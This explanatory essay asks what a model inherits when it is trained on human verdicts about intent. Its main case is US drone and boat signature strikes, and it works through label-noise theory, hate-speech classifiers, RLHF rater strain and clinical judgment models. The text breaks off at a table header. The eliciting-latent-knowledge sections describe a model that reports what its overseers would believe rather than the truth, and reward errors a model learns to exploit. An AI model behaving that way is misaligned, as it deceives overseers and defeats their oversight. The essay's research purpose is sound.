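# What an AI system inherits when it learns from people who infer intent from behaviour

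## Signature strikes, pattern-of-life analysis and training labels

Many AI systems learn from examples that people have labelled. When the label records something visible, such as a truck in a photograph, the labeller is usually right and the model learns about trucks. Intentions are harder to label because people can't see them and have to infer them from conduct, sometimes wrongly.

Suppose an analyst is watching drone video of five men with rifles, who climb into a pickup and drive towards a border. She cannot hear them and does not know their names, but she labels the group hostile because armed men on that road have often turned out to be fighters. A developer later stores the clip with her label and uses it to train a model to recognise hostile behaviour. The clip and label would be the same if the men were a village elder's bodyguards, but the model would then have learned something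 about the analyst's assumptions rather than about fighters.

An overseer is a person whose judgements train, check or correct a model, and the analyst's recorded verdict is an oversight label. What a model inherits from analysts depends on how often their verdicts are wrong and whether the mistakes follow a pattern. The fullest public record of such verdicts comes from American drone warfare. The CIA and the US military have killed people because of their behaviour, and outsiders have later identified some of the dead.

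### Strikes on named and unnamed people

A signature strike is an attack on people whose identity is unknown, chosen because their behaviour matches a pattern associated with fighters. *What's Wrong with "Signature Strikes"?* (Englund, 2016) gives two examples of such a pattern: carrying weapons at a place that terrorists frequent, and communicating with known terrorists. Observers typically watch people for several days before a strike.

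The other kind of strike, which officials call a "personality strike", targets a named person. *Living Under Drones* (2012), by Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law, describes how the Pentagon at one time chose the names. More than a hundred officials joined a video conference, looked at slides on each suspect and argued. A name might come up five or six times before it went on the list. The two law schools could not establish what process, if any, governed signature strikes.

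An attack on a named man goes wrong if the intelligence on him is mistaken or if the operators mistake someone else for him. Investigators can at least check for mistaken identity afterwards by comparing the dead man with the name. They can't do this after a signature strike, because the target was unnamed and was judged to be a fighter from his behaviour alone.

From 2002 to 2007, the United States reportedly concentrated on named leaders. In 2008 the Bush administration secretly allowed the CIA to attack suspected militants in Pakistan whose names it did not know, and the Obama administration left that permission in place. David Cloud of the *Los Angeles Times* disclosed this in May 2010. IRE, an association of investigative journalists, summarized his article in *CIA drones target unnamed suspects in Pakistan* (2010). According to that summary, the United States acknowledged killing more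 than 500 people after 2008, and the CIA had no name or only fragmentary information for the vast majority.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller concluded that most US drone attacks had been signature strikes. His abstract, reproduced in Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012), cites a Reuters report that only 8 per cent of the "militants" killed between 2008 and 2010 were top-tier targets or mid-to-high-level organisers. This figure supports his conclusion less than it appears to, because a strike on a named leader also kills the people around him, and a named target need not be senior.

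The US military has since applied the method at sea. In September 2025 it began destroying boats that it accused of carrying drugs in the Caribbean and later the Pacific. *‘Enemy KIA’*, a CNN report from that November by Cohen, Bertrand and colleagues, describes Pentagon briefers who spoke of a "target signature" and military officials who admitted that they did not know the names of the dead. Representative Sara Jacobs told The Intercept (2025) that the briefers had said the military did not need to identify the people on a vessel before striking it. By August 2026 the campaign had killed at least 221 people, according to Blackburn's CNN report *‘They are murder victims’*. The Pentagon announced that month that it was ending the operation, according to the Office of Senator Tim Kaine's *Kaine Statement on Latest Reporting on U.S. Strikes Targeting Random Fishing Boats*. Strikes have nonetheless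 continued, including one on 30 November that Ceder (2026) describes in *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*.

### The reported signatures

ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* lists the signatures that officials, most of them anonymous, had described by January 2013.

| Country | Reported signature | Who described it, and when |
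|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Convoys resembling those of al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run | Senior US and Pakistani officials, February 2008 |
| Pakistan | Training camps and gatherings of militants | US diplomatic cable, October 2009; officials, January 2010 |
| Pakistan | Unknown people assembling a car bomb in a compound | Officials, May 2010 |
| Pakistan | Travel into or out of a known al-Qaeda compound; possession of explosives | US officials, February 2011 |
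| Pakistan | Keeping company with known militants | High-level US official, September 2011 |
| Pakistan | Large groups of armed men | Senior US intelligence official, March 2012 |
| Pakistan | Armed men driving towards Afghanistan | Administration officials, April 2012; Dennis Blair, former intelligence director, January 2013 |
| Pakistan | Being a man aged 20 to 40 | Cameron Munter, former ambassador, November 2012 |
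| Yemen | Clear signs of an al-Qaeda leader, or of a plot against Americans | Administration officials, April 2012 |
| Yemen | A truck fitted out to attack the US embassy | Senior administration official, January 2013 |

Each of these is a cue, an observable feature from which an overseer infers something unobserved, and some are much stronger evidence than others. Assembling a car bomb is strong evidence because hardly anyone does it for innocent reasons, but many men in Pakistan's border districts own a rifle and ride in a truck. ProPublica and the law schools both repeat the joke that the CIA takes three men doing jumping jacks for a training camp. That joke and Munter's entry read more like complaints than rules.

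Almost none of the list is official. The Obama administration never spoke publicly about signature strikes, ProPublica notes, and in a talk that UCLA summarised, Heller said that the government classifies both the signatures and the evidence. The nearest thing to a published list is in the Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015), which gives legal guidance to all US forces. The manual starts with formal signs of belonging to an armed group, such as a rank, an oath, a uniform or a membership list. Because members usually hide these, it goes on to conduct that "might indicate" membership:

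- acting at the group's direction or within its command structure
- doing for the group what a soldier does for a state
- taking a direct part in hostilities
- entering safehouses, camps or bases that are closed to outsiders
- travelling along clandestine routes that the group uses
- travelling with members in remote places or during operations

The last few criteria come close to the signatures that officials described to reporters. The manual supports them with American court rulings about men already in detention. One court reasoned that a visitor to Afghanistan was very unlikely to end up at an al-Qaeda guesthouse by mistake. The court may well be right, but the judges in these cases had names, captured documents and records of plane tickets, whereas an analyst watching video sees only a vehicle on a road. Just Security's *Membership in a Non-State Armed Group* warns that the manual's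 criteria may cover people with only weak links to a group's military operations. Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* reports that in July 2023 the department revised its guidance on assessing information before an attack and added a subsection on verifying that a target is military.

The boat campaign is one reason to treat leaked lists with care. In December 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the military judged a crew's affiliation partly by whether drugs were on board. Six months later Senator Tim Kaine, who had seen the classified criteria, said that there were three and that evidence of narcotics was not one of them. Senator Rand Paul added that weapons were not one either. *Killing Spree* (2026), a study by the human rights group Washington Office on Latin America (WOLA), presents both accounts, but the three criteria remain secret.

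### From video to verdict

Pattern-of-life analysis means watching people's movements, contacts and routines over time to infer who they are and what they intend. According to the 2010 *Los Angeles Times* report quoted in Mother Jones (2010), the evidence came from cameras on unmanned aircraft "and from other sources about individuals and locations".

A drone's camera can follow one house or one car for hours. Wide-area cameras record vehicles and pedestrians across a whole city, and phone records show who called whom and when. Combining these sources is itself a problem, and a surveillance handbook from the Joint Chiefs of Staff starts from the commander's need to integrate collection equipment quickly, from the national level down to the tactical. The data show position, motion and contact, but not purpose, unless someone intercepts a conversation in which the people being watched explain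 themselves.

The aircraft's crew watches the feed, and so do image analysts, often on another continent, who type what they see into a chat shared with the crew. They describe a grainy shape as a "rifle" and a person as an "adult male", and people later in the process mostly read these words. The chat log is also already a set of labels that a developer could easily store.

Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel, described the logic of the inference to Cohen and colleagues: if a vessel shows characteristics a, b and c, the military presumes that it is running drugs. He acknowledged that the government might be withholding more direct information. The conclusion can also be imprecise. Jacobs said briefers told her that an "affiliate" of a drug organisation could be as much as "three hops away" from an actual member.

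A commander decides, usually with a lawyer. According to The Hill, US Africa Command sends planned airstrikes to military lawyers, who rule on whether the targets are lawful combatants, while strikes in defence of forces in imminent danger go through a different approval process. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told the Senate in June 2026 that a legal officer rules on every boat strike (Briceño, 2026). A lawyer can catch a bad rule this way, but it is much harder to catch a bad observation because the lawyer depends on the same feed and log.

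The law schools report that under Obama the CIA needed "near certainty" that no civilian would die in a strike, and that the president wanted to decide personally when it lacked that certainty. For the boats, an order of August 2025 requires "reasonable certainty" that the adult males aboard belong to a listed drug organisation or are affiliated with one. WOLA correctly calls this a lower standard, but the two standards also concern different facts. The older one concerns bystanders, and it protects them only if the analysts have correctly distinguished them from fighters. If the analysts have mistaken five bodyguards for militants, a strike can meet the standard and still kill five civilians. Neither standard specifies a numerical probability, and Heller pointed out in the UCLA talk that international law has no agreed level of certainty for attacking unknown people.

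### How a model learns from the verdict

Y is the ground truth about the group's intent, 1 if the group is hostile and 0 if it is not. X is the set of cues, which includes everything the sensors and the log record. L is the overseer's label, 1 for "hostile" and 0 for "not hostile". In a signature strike, nobody observes Y beforehand.

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes. It takes in X and returns a number q(X) between 0 and 1, its estimate that the case is hostile. Training compares q(X) with L on each example and adjusts the model's internal settings to reduce a penalty, usually

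−[ L log q(X) + (1 − L) log(1 − q(X)) ].

The penalty is small when the estimate is near the label and grows steeply when the model is confident and disagrees with the label. Given plenty of examples, a sufficiently flexible model ends up close to q(X) = P(L = 1 | X), the share of cases with those cues that overseers mark as hostile. What the user wanted was P(Y = 1 | X), the share that really are hostile. For any particular set of cues x, the two are related like this:

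P(L = 1 | x) = P(Y = 1 | x) · h(x) + P(Y = 0 | x) · f(x)

h(x) is the fraction of hostile groups that overseers mark as hostile, and f(x) is the fraction of harmless groups that they mark as hostile by mistake. Suppose 10 of every 100 armed groups in pickups are hostile, and overseers mark all 10 along with 60 of the other 90. The model learns to give such groups a 0.70 probability of being hostile when the true figure is 0.10, and its training measure records no error because 0.70 matches the labels. Real models have limited data and flexibility, so they never match the labels perfectly and can do somewhat better or worse than the overseers.

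Armed forces want systems of this general kind. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, quote a US Air Force funding call for software that learns to recognise targets from synthetic data and for software that automatically passes target cues from surveillance sensors to weapons. Synthetic data removes the need for an overseer's label when the question is whether an object is a tank, because whoever generated the image already knows the answer. Synthetic data about intent still depends on human judgement, because someone must decide how hostile people behave in order to generate it.

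Labels can also train a reward model, which learns from human judgements and then scores another model's outputs during training. Typically people see two outputs, A and B, and pick the better one. The reward model gives each a score r, and training adjusts the scores until

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

matches how often people prefer A. A second model then produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more common.

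A classifier that treats rifles as a sign of hostility makes that mistake only when it encounters harmless men carrying rifles. But a model trained against a reward model produces the outputs that the reward model scores. If the reward model wrongly rewards some feature, training steers the model towards that feature. The mistake then becomes an exploitable error, which is a systematic false positive that the model can learn to trigger for reward.

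### Error, base rate and precision

A random error is unrelated to the features of the case, as when a tired analyst clicks the wrong box. If four colleagues judge the same clip independently, the majority will usually correct the mistake. A systematic error recurs whenever a certain cue is present. If everyone in the unit has learned to read a rifle as a sign of hostility, adding more of its analysts will not correct the error, because they will make it too.

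The base rate is the share of the whole population that belongs to the class sought, and precision is the share of marked cases that are marked correctly. People often overlook how strongly precision depends on the base rate. If 20 of 1,000 groups of men are hostile, an overseer who catches 18 of them and wrongly marks only 5 per cent of the rest produces 49 false positives. Of the 67 marked groups, 18 are hostile, a precision of about 27 per cent. If half the groups were hostile, the same overseer would reach a precision of about 95 per cent with no change in skill.

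The head of the US Coast Guard told Senator Paul that about one in five vessels stopped on suspicion of carrying contraband over 13 months in 2024 and 2025 had none aboard. The Coast Guard could produce this figure only because its officers boarded and searched the boats. WOLA calls the result 80 per cent accuracy, but strictly it is precision, which does not measure how many smugglers went undetected. The figure is also only a rough guide to the later strikes, which use other criteria, and some crews may have thrown their cargo overboard.

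### Three answers and where they part

A model trained on its overseers' verdicts may copy them, improve on them or end up worse than they are. If it copies them, it learns P(L = 1 | X) and so repeats their mistakes on every new case, faster and more consistently than they could. It could improve on them because it learns from thousands of verdicts where an analyst sees a few, so scattered mistakes could average out, leaving the real connection between cues and intent. It could end up worse if training amplifies or exploits their mistakes.

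The cues may not reveal intent. If bodyguards and fighters look alike from the air, then P(Y = 1 | X) is the same for both, and no amount of video will separate them, whatever officials claim about accuracy. Errors in the overseers' labels tend to average out if they are independent. But if overseers share a habit of treating rifles as a sign of hostility, averaging won't remove the error, and a model can learn to exploit it during training.

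The remaining dispute is over whether the overseer ever learns the truth about a target. An overseer who does can correct the label, and a developer can then measure the model against the facts instead of against the overseer's original judgment. Boarding a boat reveals the truth within the hour. A missile destroys most of the evidence, and if the rules for counting the dead treat an unidentified man as a fighter, the record will show the original label as confirmed without independent evidence.

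## The view that the model copies its overseers' mistakes

The simplest of the three answers is that a model trained on people's verdicts becomes a copy of those people. *AGI Ruin* (2022), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, puts this view bluntly. In it, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky describes human raters' mistakes as "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". Learning algorithms pick up regularities like these, so whatever model best predicts the raters' answers will predict their wrong answers too. Yudkowsky also argues that a powerful system maximising such ratings would kill the people giving them, but the copying view doesn't depend on this further claim about optimisation.

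### Why training settles on the overseer's probability

Training usually minimises log loss, the penalty set out earlier. Take all the cases that share one set of cues x, and let p be the share of them that overseers mark. If the model answers q for these cases, its average penalty is

C(q) = −[ p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q) ]

and the slope of that curve is

C′(q) = (q − p) / (q(1 − q)).

The slope is negative while q is below p and positive once q is above it, so the penalty is lowest at q = p. Any other answer costs an extra

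p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is always greater than zero. Since p is P(L = 1 | x), a flexible enough model with enough data converges on the chance that an overseer would mark the case. Y, the truth about the group, appears nowhere in the calculation.

The armed groups in pickups from the previous section show how strongly training favours the overseers' mistakes. Overseers marked 70 of every 100 such groups as hostile, but only 10 were. A model that outputs 0.70 receives an average penalty of 0.61, using natural logarithms, while one that outputs the correct probability, 0.10, receives 1.64. Training would therefore move a model that started at 0.10 to 0.70.

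The size of the gap depends on the overseers' error rates. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, derive the formula given earlier, which links the labels to the truth. Subtracting P(Y = 1 | x) from both sides gives

P(L = 1 | x) − P(Y = 1 | x) = f(x) · P(Y = 0 | x) − (1 − h(x)) · P(Y = 1 | x)

where f(x) is again the fraction of harmless groups that overseers mark and h(x) the fraction of hostile ones. The first term is the false positives and the second is the misses. The model's answer is right only if the two happen to cancel among cases with the same cues. For the pickups, the first term is 0.60 and the second is zero.

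### More data and more overseers

A bigger archive would not fix this, because two different worlds can produce the same clips and labels. In one, 70 of every 100 armed groups in pickups are hostile, and overseers never make a mistake. In the other, 10 are hostile, and overseers mark those 10 and 60 harmless groups as hostile. An algorithm that uses only the archive can't tell which world the archive came from, whether it holds a hundred clips or a hundred million.

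Im and Grigas proved that when the rate of labelling errors varies from case to case, some error remains in the worst case however large the sample, and it is proportional to the average rate of labelling errors. They conclude that learning from faulty labels is impossible without some clean examples or strong assumptions about the data.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, locate the trouble more exactly. They define a "relative signal strength" for each set of cues, which measures how much the labels reveal about the likelier true answer. With two classes it is

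max{ (P(L = 1 | x) − ½) / (P(Y = 1 | x) − ½), 0 }.

For the pickups, the fraction is 0.20 divided by −0.40. That is negative, so the signal strength is zero, because the labels and the truth lean in opposite directions. Suppose that up to a share ε of all cases have little or no signal. Zhu and colleagues show that no learning rule can then guarantee an excess error (the error above that of the best possible classifier) lower than ε/2 plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows. If a tenth of cases are like the pickups, no rule can guarantee an excess error below five percentage points.

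These theorems describe the worst case, so they give no figure for any particular archive. The same analysis also shows that the copying view is weaker when the most common label for each set of cues is still the correct one. A classifier trained without correcting for the errors will then approach the best one available. Random errors usually meet this condition, and the rival view that a model can judge better than its overseers starts from this result.

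Hiring more overseers helps with some errors and not others. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as a measurement and write it as the truth plus three errors:

label = truth + error from the case + error from the annotator + error from the moment

Labelling errors can come from the moment, the annotator or the case. Errors from the moment are caused by tiredness or distraction. Errors from the annotator reflect something lasting about the person, such as a lack of expertise. Errors from the case come from the material itself, such as a blurred or partly hidden image, and can mislead even skilled and attentive people. Averaging over many annotators reduces errors from the moment. It also reduces errors from the annotators if their tendencies differ, though analysts from the same unit may share them. It doesn't reduce errors from the case,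 because every annotator looked at the same material. Chew and colleagues found evidence of all three kinds of error when they fitted an extended version of their model to a language dataset labelled by several people. They did not study surveillance, but grainy drone video is the kind of material they have in mind.

Majority voting can even make things worse when each overseer is more likely to be wrong than right, because it amplifies whatever most voters tend to think. Suppose each overseer, judging separately, has a two-in-three chance of wrongly marking a harmless armed group in a pickup. A majority vote among three overseers would be wrong 74 per cent of the time, and a vote among nine would be wrong 86 per cent of the time.

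### A worked example with 100,000 people

A district has 100,000 people, of whom 500 are fighters. Overseers mark everyone who regularly visits a compound where fighters meet, but the compound also has the only fuel pump for miles. They mark 400 of the fighters (80 per cent) and 995 of the other 99,500 people (1 per cent). Of the 1,395 people marked, 400 are fighters, so precision is about 29 per cent.

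The overseers have some reason to trust the cue. A regular visitor to the compound has a 29 per cent chance of being a fighter, compared with 0.5 per cent for a random resident. The overseers' mistake is to treat this evidence as conclusive.

One cue determines every verdict, so a model trained on these verdicts easily learns to mark the same 1,395 people. The developer then tests it in the usual way, on held-out labels, which are verdicts set aside before training. The table compares this model with an imaginary one that marks only the 500 fighters.

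| Measure | Copy of the overseers | Model that marks exactly the fighters |
|---|---|---|
| People marked | 1,395 | 500 |
| Marked people whom overseers also marked | 100% | 80% |
| Overseers' marks that the model reproduces | 100% | 29% |
| Marked people who are fighters | 29% | 100% |
| Fighters found | 80% | 100% |

A test on held-out labels can produce only the second and third rows. On that test, the copy gets a perfect score and the flawless model appears to miss 71 per cent of its targets, so a developer who used it to choose between them would discard the flawless model.

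Checking the copy against the truth would expose the fault, unless the developer reports only overall accuracy. The copy is wrong about 995 harmless people and 100 fighters, so it is right about 98.9 per cent of the district. A model that marked nobody would be right about 99.5 per cent, even though it would miss every fighter.

The model also doesn't learn how uncertain the overseers were, because the archive stored only their verdicts. An analyst who ticked "hostile" may have thought only "possibly". If the training labels recorded the truth, a model using this cue would give each visitor a probability of about 0.29 of being hostile, and everyone else about 0.001. Trained on the verdicts, it gives visitors a probability near 1.

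### The human simulator

In this example the model's only evidence is the overseers' cue. A capable model might extract much more from the same video. It might connect the pickup's route with a meeting of elders that the analyst had never heard of, because doing so helps it predict where the truck will go next. One might hope it would use this information when asked about intent.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge* why a model might not copy its overseers' mistakes. They imagine a building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. A learned predictor takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions by the building's machinery, and forecasts what the camera will show afterwards. People approve the actions if the diamond still appears to be there in the forecast. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might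 let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. To forecast the picture correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues say that in this sense it "knows" that the diamond has gone.

They then add a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train it on simple scenes in which they are sure of the answer. Two quite different reporters could result:

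- The direct translator looks up what the predictor's state implies about the diamond and puts that into human terms.
- The human simulator takes the forecast footage, works out what a person who saw it would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

In the simple scenes people are always right, so the two reporters give identical answers and receive identical penalties. Their answers differ only when the footage would fool a person. The translator then reports the theft, while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Training has given no reason to prefer either. If the people who label the simple scenes ever make a systematic mistake, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces the mistake while the translator is penalised for answering correctly.

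A direct translator would answer that the men in the pickup are escorting an elder, while a human simulator would answer that they are hostile, because an analyst who saw five rifles would have said so.

Christiano and colleagues tried several ways of ruling out the simulator and found a counterexample to each. In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool a second person who is watching, and then labels the scene using inside knowledge. These labels rule out a reporter that imitates the watcher, but not one that draws the best conclusion any human could reach from the footage. That reporter still fails when a trick depends on physics that no human understands. Another proposal penalises complicated reporters, in the hope that honesty is the simpler policy. But translation may be more complicated than simulation, because a translator needs a full description, in the predictor's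 own terms, of everything people have a word for, whereas a simulator needs only people's rough rules for recognising those things.

The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for new ideas. One idea, described in its *ELK prize results*, was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage looks the same. But a simulator can use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible, so its answers vary without becoming more honest.

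Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned the informal 2021 argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs showing which variables affect which others, what an agent can observe and what earns it reward. They call an agent "robustly capable" if it chooses the best-rewarded behaviour under every possible change in its surroundings, and an "evaluation simulator" if it gives whatever answer its evaluator would believe. The first theorem states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. The second states that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not favour one robustly capable agent over another may produce either an evaluation simulator or an honest agent.

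The first theorem is the one that matters for verdicts about intent, because a model can learn a mistake that follows a cue. Friedl and colleagues distinguish such mistakes from noisy ones, which nobody can predict and which may leave the incentive for honesty intact. However, no real model is robustly capable in their sense, and a weaker one may fail to learn its overseers' habits. The first theorem also assumes that the agent's answer affects only its own reward. That assumption is reasonable for training on stored clips, but poor for a deployed system whose answer can lead to a missile strike. Despite the paper's title, the impossibility result applies only to training methods that use behaviour alone, and does not rule out methods that inspect a model's internal workings.

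Some researchers think that models contain information about what is true and that it can be found. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models could often estimate whether their own answers were correct, and in which researchers located truth-related information inside models without using labels. It proposes telling the model during training how good the oversight behind each label was, then asking it in use for the answer an ideal evaluator would give. This is a sensible response to the simulator problem, but it requires the model to extrapolate to a quality of oversight from which it has never seen a label, and a simulator might extrapolate to a slightly more careful analyst instead of to the truth.

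Christiano and colleagues worried less about faulty labels than Yudkowsky does. They saw many promising ways to remove or tolerate them, such as penalising only those answers that a person is confident are wrong, or training a second AI to point out how the person might be mistaken. They thought the tie between the two reporters was the more fundamental obstacle. But they reckon that if an honest reporter needs 10,000 examples, training can tolerate only an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. The overseers in the district of 100,000 people were wrong about 1.1 per cent of cases, more than a hundred times that rate. The remedies would also require overseers who can tell when they are unsure, and the people who trusted the compound rule had no warning that they might be wrong.

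### Hate-speech classifiers

The support so far comes from argument or proof. To measure inheritance, researchers need labels with a known bias and a model trained on them. Hate speech labels are a reasonable place to look, because annotators have to judge a writer's purpose from the words alone. The main study's definition of hate speech covers language that "intends to attack the dignity of a group of people".

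In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) followed stereotypes through each stage of building a classifier. They asked 857 American adults to rate eight social groups for warmth and competence, and then to label 56 posts that mentioned those groups. Trained annotators had disagreed about all of these posts. Participants applied 3 per cent more hate labels to posts about a group for each extra point of competence they gave it on an eight-point scale. They also disagreed more about how to label posts about groups they considered less competent.

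The second stage used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 trained annotators had labelled. This time Davani and colleagues measured stereotypes by how closely a group's name was associated with words for warmth or competence in a statistical model of English Wikipedia. The trained annotators again disagreed more about posts on groups stereotyped as less competent, but they applied more hate labels to those posts, whereas the untrained participants had applied fewer. Davani and colleagues suggest that training had made the annotators more alert to attacks on marginalised groups, or that such groups attract more hate on Gab.

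In the last stage, the researchers trained three kinds of classifier on the Gab posts, 100 times each, holding back a fifth of the posts for testing each time. All three produced more false positives for groups stereotyped as cold or incompetent. In BERT, a widely used language model, each extra point of perceived competence was associated with 20 per cent fewer false positives, and each extra point of perceived warmth with 8 per cent fewer. BERT wrongly flagged every harmless post that mentioned "bisexual", but about 3 per cent of those that mentioned "Buddhist".

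Davani and colleagues conclude that classifiers reflect the stereotypes in their data. The result is real, but it supports the copying view less than the paper's title implies. They had no ground truth, so they counted a prediction as false when it disagreed with the annotators' majority vote. A classifier that copied the annotators perfectly would therefore have had no false positives. The classifiers instead departed from their labels in a stereotyped direction, which looks more like exaggeration than copying.

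The stereotypes may not have come from the annotators either. BERT had already been trained on a great deal of text before it was given any hate labels. The simplest of the three classifiers is more informative on this point because it had no earlier training and used only the words in the Gab posts. It showed the same link with competence, at less than half the strength. Even this link could arise from accurate labels. If posts about some group really are hateful more often, a crude classifier will learn to treat the group's name as a sign of hate. The study establishes an association between stereotypes and errors, but it cannot show how much of that association came from the annotators' judgement.

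### Raters under strain

The newest argument for inheritance concerns the raters' state of mind. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) examines the labels used to train chatbot reward models. Some raters spend long shifts reading about abuse, violence or self-harm. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that strained raters come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. The reward model would then learn an effect of the raters' distress as if it were a feature of good answers.

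Their model of how this happens is short. Let p₀ be the chance that an unstrained rater prefers response A to response B, let s be the share of labels that strained raters give, and let d be the amount by which strain changes the preference. The share of labels favouring A is then

p₀ + s · d.

The number of raters doesn't appear in this expression, so recruiting more of them under the same conditions doesn't change the shift. If strain affects a fifth of the labels and raises the preference for A by 15 percentage points, an even split of 0.50 becomes 0.53. A reward model that fits these labels exactly will widen the gap between the scores of A and B by log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. That is tiny for a single pair, but it matters if the same shift recurs across every conversation about grief or loneliness, because a chatbot trained against those scores can learn to exploit the error.

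Shared working conditions also make the shift harder to estimate, because they make raters' judgements correlated. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, then by a standard formula from survey statistics they provide only as much independent information as 48 separate people. The correlation doesn't enlarge the shift. Testing the reward model on held-out labels doesn't help, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, because labels from the same strained raters contain the same shift, which was also the problem with the 1,395 marked people.

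The algebra is sound, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have measured none of its inputs. They say they chose the values of s, d and the correlation for illustration. Their evidence that raters suffer strain comes mainly from content moderation, a similar job, and they acknowledge having little direct evidence about people who rank chatbot responses. Their most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for unconditional comfort grows with exposure to distressing material. Testing this would require individual rating histories, which AI companies keep private. Their planned pilot study would instead give 200 prompts to three successive versions of one openly available model and check whether their measures of emotional style are reliable. A positive result would show that the versions differ in style, but not whether rater strain contributed to the difference.

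## The view that the model can judge better than its overseers

A reward model learns the effect of strain on raters when it pushes them all towards the same answer, but may not when it only makes them erratic, because a model fitted to thousands of verdicts tends to smooth out the odd ones. If enough of people's mistakes are erratic, a model trained on their verdicts can judge better than they do.

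In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes traces the idea to Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, who in 1923 suggested fitting equations to the decisions of people who judged corn. By 1970 psychologists were fitting equations to clinicians' judgments, and the equation was often more accurate than the clinician it was modelled on.

### Equations fitted to clinicians

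In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed the ratings of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated the same 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, based on 11 scores per patient from a personality questionnaire. All the patients had clear diagnoses of either psychosis or neurosis, which Goldberg could use to check the ratings.

For each psychologist he fitted an equation of the form

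predicted rating = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₁x₁₁

where the x's are a patient's scores and the b's are weights, chosen to bring the equation as close as possible to that psychologist's own ratings. The diagnoses played no part in the fitting, just as ground truth plays no part in training on oversight labels.

The average psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The average equation had a correlation of 0.31. The gain was small, but 86 per cent of the equations were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. When Goldberg fitted the equations to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72 per cent of the comparisons.

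Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave a correlation of 0.35, which was better than modelling a typical one. An equation fitted to those averages reached only 0.33, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. A simple formula derived from real diagnoses reached 0.44, so the equations fitted to individual psychologists had closed less than a fifth of the gap between a typical psychologist and that formula.

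### The lens model equation

Goldberg explained these results with the lens model equation, which psychologists had worked out in 1964 to split a judge's accuracy into parts:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

- r is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judgements and the truth.
- Re is how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth.
- Rs is how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judge, and is usually read as the judge's consistency.
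- G is the correlation between the predictions of those two weighted sums, so it measures how well the judge's weights match the right ones.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge makes good use of patterns that a weighted sum can't express, or of information missing from the recorded cues.

An equation fitted to the judge applies the same weights every time, so its own Rs is 1, the second term disappears, and its accuracy is G·Re.

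Suppose that Re = 0.6, Rs = 0.7 and C = 0. A judge who weighs the cues almost correctly, with G = 0.9, has an accuracy of 0.38, and the equation fitted to that judge has an accuracy of 0.54. For a judge with badly wrong weights, G = 0.3, the figures are 0.13 and 0.18. Both equations improve on their judges by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 43 per cent, because they remove only inconsistency. The bad judge's equation keeps the bad weights, so it is still far less accurate than the good judge. If the weights pointed the wrong way overall, with G = −0.3, greater consistency would lower the accuracy from −0.13 to −0.18.

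Having several judges doesn't solve this if they share a misconception, as Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser warned in a 1965 book that Goldberg quotes.

A positive C makes the judge more accurate relative to the equation. In the example, the judge with good weights would need a C of about 0.28 to match the equation, but the judge with bad weights would need only about 0.09. Goldberg's average psychologist had G = 0.68, Re = 0.46, Rs = 0.77 and C = 0.08. Replacing that psychologist with an equation gained about 0.07 by removing inconsistency and lost a little under 0.05 by discarding the knowledge behind C, so the net gain was small.

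### What the judge contributes

Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, found the same effect in his department's graduate admissions committee. In 1969 the teaching staff rated 111 students who had entered between 1964 and 1967. The committee's original ratings correlated at 0.19 with the staff's, while an equation fitted to the committee's ratings correlated at 0.25. The committee's figure rests on only 23 students because its rating scale had changed from year to year. The comparison also leaves out the applicants it had rejected, since nobody could rate them.

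In 1971 Dawes argued that the committee had followed sound principles inconsistently and that the equation had recovered those principles. This explanation required that the committee's lapses not be systematically related to the cues it was considering. Dawes withdrew it a year later in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), writing "I was wrong." He had asked an assistant to build 10,000 equations for each set of data with random weights, fixing only the direction of each cue, so that a higher test score, for instance, always counted in an applicant's favour. The 1979 article compares the average accuracy of these equations with that of the judges.

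| Task | Judges | Equations fitted to the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
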